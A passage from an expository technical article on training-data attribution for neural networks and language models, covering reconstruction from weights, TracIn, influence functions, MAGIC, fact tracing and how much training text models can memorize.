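A more basic difficulty is that the equation has many solutions. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct them for two-layer ReLU networks. The gradient changes linearly with the input as long as the same hidden units are active. Two training images of the same class that activate the same units can therefore be merged into a weighted average without changing the sum. For example, in a linear model, examples at 1 and 3 with multipliers of 0.5 contribute the same as one example at 2 with a multiplier of 1. One image can likewise be split into two that lie on opposite sides of it.

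Refael and colleagues prove that if the training images don't span the whole space of possible inputs, then for any distance r, some other set of inputs satisfies the equation even though every member is more than r from every training image. All of these inputs can lie on the margin, so knowing the margin doesn't rule them out. MNIST nearly meets the condition of not spanning the input space, because most of its images are largely black.

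The counting argument therefore does not hold in general, because many of the equations can be redundant. Prior knowledge, such as the valid range of pixel values, narrows the search. Refael and colleagues tested this by shifting the pixel values of CIFAR images before training, then running the search with no information about the shift. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed completely. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several images, as merging would produce.

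They conclude that more thoroughly trained networks are less vulnerable, whereas Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The two results are compatible because Haim and colleagues restricted the search to valid pixel values. Closer convergence makes the true images fit the equation better, but it also allows more distant false solutions, which an attacker who knows the pixel range can exclude. A real attacker would usually know it, so the theorem offers less protection than the paper's title suggests, though it does show that the weights alone don't identify the training set.

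*ImpMIA* (2025) describes these reconstruction methods as limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. It uses the same equation for membership inference, the easier task of identifying which examples in a pool of real candidates were in the training set. It looks for the candidates whose gradients best account for the weights, so it doesn't have to reconstruct any images.

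## Language models: crediting outputs to training text

A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Each position in its training text is a training example. The input is the context c (the tokens so far), and the target is the next token y. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y | c), as for other classifiers.

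### The sum for one token

If we treat log-probabilities as the outputs, as Bell and colleagues do for classifiers, every loss derivative is −1. Under gradient flow, the integral formula for the log-probability of a token v after a context c becomes

log p(v | c) = log p₀(v | c) + Σⱼ ∫ ∇log pₜ(v | c) · ∇log pₜ(yⱼ | cⱼ) dt

where p₀ is the model before training, pₜ is the model at time t, and j runs over every position in the training text. The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so credit for a whole answer adds up in the same way. (Most language models train with a form of Adam, which makes the formula less accurate and its comparisons asymmetric.)

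The smallest language models predict each word from only the previous one, using a separate adjustable score for every pair of words. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat" and "dog", and all scores start equal. A step of size ε on the phrase "the cat" raises the score of "cat" after "the" by 2ε/3 and lowers the other two scores after "the" by ε/3. Predictions after "dog" stay the same because they use different scores, so the dot product of the gradients is zero. In this model, only training positions with the same context contribute to a prediction. A transformer uses the same weights for all contexts, so any position in the training text can contribute to any prediction. The theorem doesn't determine which positions contribute most.

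### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining starts from random weights, so the bias term is a nearly useless guess and the sum covers everything the model learned. In fine-tuning, the bias term is the pretrained model's prediction, so the sum covers only what fine-tuning changed.

With records of both runs, we could write the final model as the randomly initialized network plus a sum over the pretraining text and a sum over the fine-tuning text. But the gradients in the second sum also depend on pretraining. In the model f = uvx, suppose pretraining raises u from 1 to 3 and fine-tuning then raises v by 0.1, which raises the output at x = 1 by 0.3. Using the formula, we would credit all of this increase to the fine-tuning examples, even though the same change in v would have raised the output by only 0.1 without pretraining.

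In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. In the simplest version, an answer s changes the weights by ε(r − b)∇log p(s), where r is its reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. For small steps, the chain rule again gives a sum over examples, with r − b as the coefficient. But the examples are texts that the model produced, and different weights would have produced different texts. Domingos's theorem assumes a fixed training set, so it covers this case only if, after the run, we treat the answers as that fixed set.

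In reinforcement learning, a sampled output can make the opposite output more likely. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w starts at 0. "Yes" has a reward of 1, "no" has a reward of 0, and the baseline is 0.5. With a step size of 1, each update adds to w the reward minus the baseline, multiplied by the gradient of the sampled answer's log-probability. A sampled "yes" therefore raises w by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a sampled "no" also raises it by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The model could in principle learn to say "yes" entirely from examples in which it said "no", which is hard to describe as matching a question against stored answers.

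### TracIn and influence functions

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, had turned such sums into a practical tool nine months before Domingos posted his theorem. Their method, TracIn, starts with simple bookkeeping. If every training step uses one example, we can credit that example with the fall in the loss on a test example z′ during the step. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in the loss over the run. Since nobody knows the test examples in advance, TracIn approximates the credits from k saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

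TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, wᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ is the step size around it. Each loss gradient is a loss derivative times the gradient of the output, so TracIn is in effect a path kernel sampled at a few checkpoints and weighted by the loss derivatives of both examples. Weighting by both makes it symmetric, unlike Domingos's loss-weighted kernel. It also means z′ needs a target, but for language models the token we want to explain can serve as the target.

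The approximation worked well in a small test. Pruthi and colleagues used gradients to predict how single training steps would change the loss of a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss flattens. However, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. The resulting score compares gradients at the final weights and uses no other information about the training path.

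The checkpoint version does have one advantage, which is that it gives two identical training examples the same score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that the step-by-step version almost certainly gives them different scores, because the model is trained on them at different times.

Influence functions address a different question: how would the loss on z′ change if we trained the model again without z? They estimate the answer from the final weights alone:

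influence(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on z′. The inverse Hessian accounts for how far the weights would move if z were removed from the training data. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) says that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example.

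### Credit is not the effect of removal

Two small training sets for the model f(x) = wx show how far the credit given to a training example can differ from the effect of removing it. In both cases, gradient flow starts at w = 0 and runs for 10 units of time.

| Training set | Example | Credit for the final weight | Change in w if we train without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) and (−1, −2) | (2, 4) | 1.6 | 0 |
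| | (−1, −2) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) | −9.5 | +1 |
| | (1, 2) | 10.5 | −1 |

In the first set, the second example contributes 0.4x to the trained model, but training without it still ends at w = 2 because the first example then contributes the missing 0.4x. Removing only the first example also changes nothing. Influence functions correctly predict no change in either case, since the loss gradients are zero at w = 2. But adding the two estimates also predicts no change from removing both examples, which would actually leave the weight at 0.

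Pruthi and colleagues argue for TracIn using the case of training data that contain near copies. Deleting one copy will probably have no effect, they say, even though the copies are influential together. This is a good reason to want a measure of credit, but not a good reason to treat that measure as a prediction of what deletion would do.

In the second set, the examples have conflicting targets, and w settles at 1. Their errors never reach zero, so their credits keep growing in opposite directions. After a training time of 100, the credits are −99.5 and 100.5, although the model has hardly changed since time 10. Such conflicts are common in language data, because the same context can continue in many ways. A large credit may therefore result from long training on conflicting examples. The influence-function estimate for removing (1, 0) is +0.5, half the true change. The estimate is accurate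 only for small changes to the data, and here the removed example is half the dataset.

### Predicting the effect of removal

To predict the effect of removing a training example accurately, a method has to account for how its absence would change every later training step. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do this by first multiplying each example's loss by an adjustable number, normally 1, where 0 means removal. They then work backwards through the whole training run to calculate the derivative of the final model's loss on a test example with respect to these numbers. They keep the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so the prediction applies to one specific model.

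Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions. They repeatedly removed a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, trained again, and measured the loss on exam-style questions. The rank correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.97 on average. TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in an influence function, need less computation but did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20 per cent, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset.

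In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later fine-tuned a language model of 92 million parameters on 2,048 passages of children's stories, each 512 tokens long. They used exact derivatives to predict the effect of removing passages, then compared the predictions with results from 300 retrained models. The correlation was 0.995 when 1 per cent of the passages were removed and 0.996 when 5 per cent were. For an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, the correlations were lower, at 0.91 and 0.78.

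These are the best results so far for predicting the effect of removing training examples, but both language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning. The method also needs a lot of computation, which Ilyas and Engstrom put at three to five times that of training for each test example. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduced this by measuring combinations of test examples, but with 100 backward passes for 500 test examples, their best correlation on the language model was about 0.55.

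Such accurate predictions show that these models' outputs depend almost additively on their fine-tuning data, as long as the changes are small. They do not show that the finished models contain the data, because the calculation takes the training examples and the saved run as inputs.

### Concentrated or spread out

*Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC to study how animal advocates' Wikipedia edits affect a language model trained on them. The researchers ranked 236 training documents by their influence on 80 questions about animal welfare, in five runs with different data orders. In every run, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits. For general questions about the same subjects, advocacy edits made up 50 per cent of the top ten, the level expected by chance.

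Deleting the highest-ranked examples can also change a model's answers. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test with planted falsehoods, made by swapping entities such as Italy for Canada. The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained. The new models gave the false answers less often than models retrained after simpler baseline methods were used to choose the removals.

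Engel and colleagues got a different result using surrogates, which are tangent-kernel machines fitted to trained networks. They credited each training example with its term in the kernel sum plus an equal share of the bias term. For BERT, the surrogate's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the network's. When they plotted the credits for image classifiers, they never found a few examples dominating. They therefore warn that showing a user only the few highest-ranked examples can be misleading.

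How widely credit appears to be spread across the training text depends on the method as well as the model. Their kernel divides each gradient by its length, and they found that credit was distributed differently without this step. However, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* reports that keeping the lengths gives too much credit to outliers with very large gradients.

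A surrogate can help trace a specific fault. Engel and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a tenth of the pictures had a yellow square and a false label. They flagged a new picture if at least three of the five training pictures most similar to it had the square. This caught every tampered picture, with almost no false alarms.

An accurate surrogate is weak evidence that the network itself works by comparing inputs with training examples. In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) fitted kernel machines to the gradients of a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The kernel machine was about 99 per cent accurate even when the network's weights were random and the network performed no better than chance, so its accuracy could not have come from anything the network had learned. Engel and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring agreement with the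 network instead of accuracy alone.

### Shared wording or shared content

If a language model answered by looking up similar texts, the texts that influence a factual answer should be the ones that state the fact. Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, that early work found that surface features affected the influence scores more than meaning did.

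*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) extended the search to the pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Its method, TrackStar, was better than earlier gradient methods at finding texts that state a fact and texts that affect the model's predictions. But BM25, a classic search formula that matches words without using the model, was still better at finding texts that state the fact, partly because texts that don't state a fact can still influence the model's answer. The texts that state a fact and the texts that influence the answer overlapped more in better models.

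Sindlinger and colleagues tested three kinds of influence score on GPT-2-style models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For a property such as a grammatical construction or a fact, they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that had the property, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether the scores ranked those sentences highly. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but many did not have the property itself.

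This is not necessarily a failure of the scores, because models can learn a construction from related ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases of the type "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned to handle such phrases, helped by related constructions, so they must have learned something more general than a list of examples.

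Some failures do come from the scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, so they knew which texts had taught each one. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N source texts that appeared among the N highest-ranked texts.

| Method | Recall, 1 text per fact | Recall, 50 texts per fact |
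|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 0.9 | below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Adding irrelevant texts worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the source texts.

One cause is the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives a token of the training text. This factor, which also affected the exact path kernel, gives a very low score at the final weights to a text the model knows almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each text. In one difficult case, with 50 texts per fact and misleading wording, these changes raised the recall of a plain gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00.

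Which texts appear to matter also depends on the scoring method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or word overlap. Scores agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but agreement across kinds was low and varied with the task. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the examples that move a model most towards its final weights change during pretraining. The stored-examples reading needs a definite notion of similarity, and these methods do not supply a common one.

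### Evidence that a model has stored a text

Extraction attacks, in which a researcher gets a model to reproduce training text word for word, provide direct evidence of storage only if the model could not have produced the text without having seen it. A model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly without having stored any particular text. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues cite 2021 work by Carlini and colleagues as evidence that networks can memorize private records.

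We can measure in bits how much a training text contributes to a model's prediction. Suppose a model trained on a text containing a random ten-digit phone number gives that number a probability of 0.9, while a model that never saw the number gives it one in ten billion. The first model has stored about 33 bits about the number, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Now suppose only the first model trained on a particular text containing a familiar proverb, but both models give the proverb's last word a probability of 0.9. That text contributed zero bits to the prediction.

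In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to measure how much information a model can store. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For GPT-style models, the stored information levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter as the dataset grew.

Other setups give figures below 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2 bits per adapter parameter, which may be below its full capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), transformers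 trained to memorize random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. The amount depends on the architecture, the training and the kind of data.

Even at the highest capacity figure, a model cannot store all its training text in ordinary pretraining. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which leaves at most 0.18 bits of capacity per token. If recording a passage exactly takes about 3 bits per token beyond what general patterns can predict, the model can store at most 6 per cent of its training text word for word. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would still have room for 3.6 million passages of 500 tokens each.

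Domingos's sum, by contrast, includes every position in the training text. It has the same form for the phone number and the proverb, and it applies whether or not the model can recite a passage, so we can't infer from it which texts a model has stored. The path formula holds throughout the change that Morris and colleagues found, in which models memorize until their capacity is full, and then memorization of individual examples falls as the models begin to generalize.
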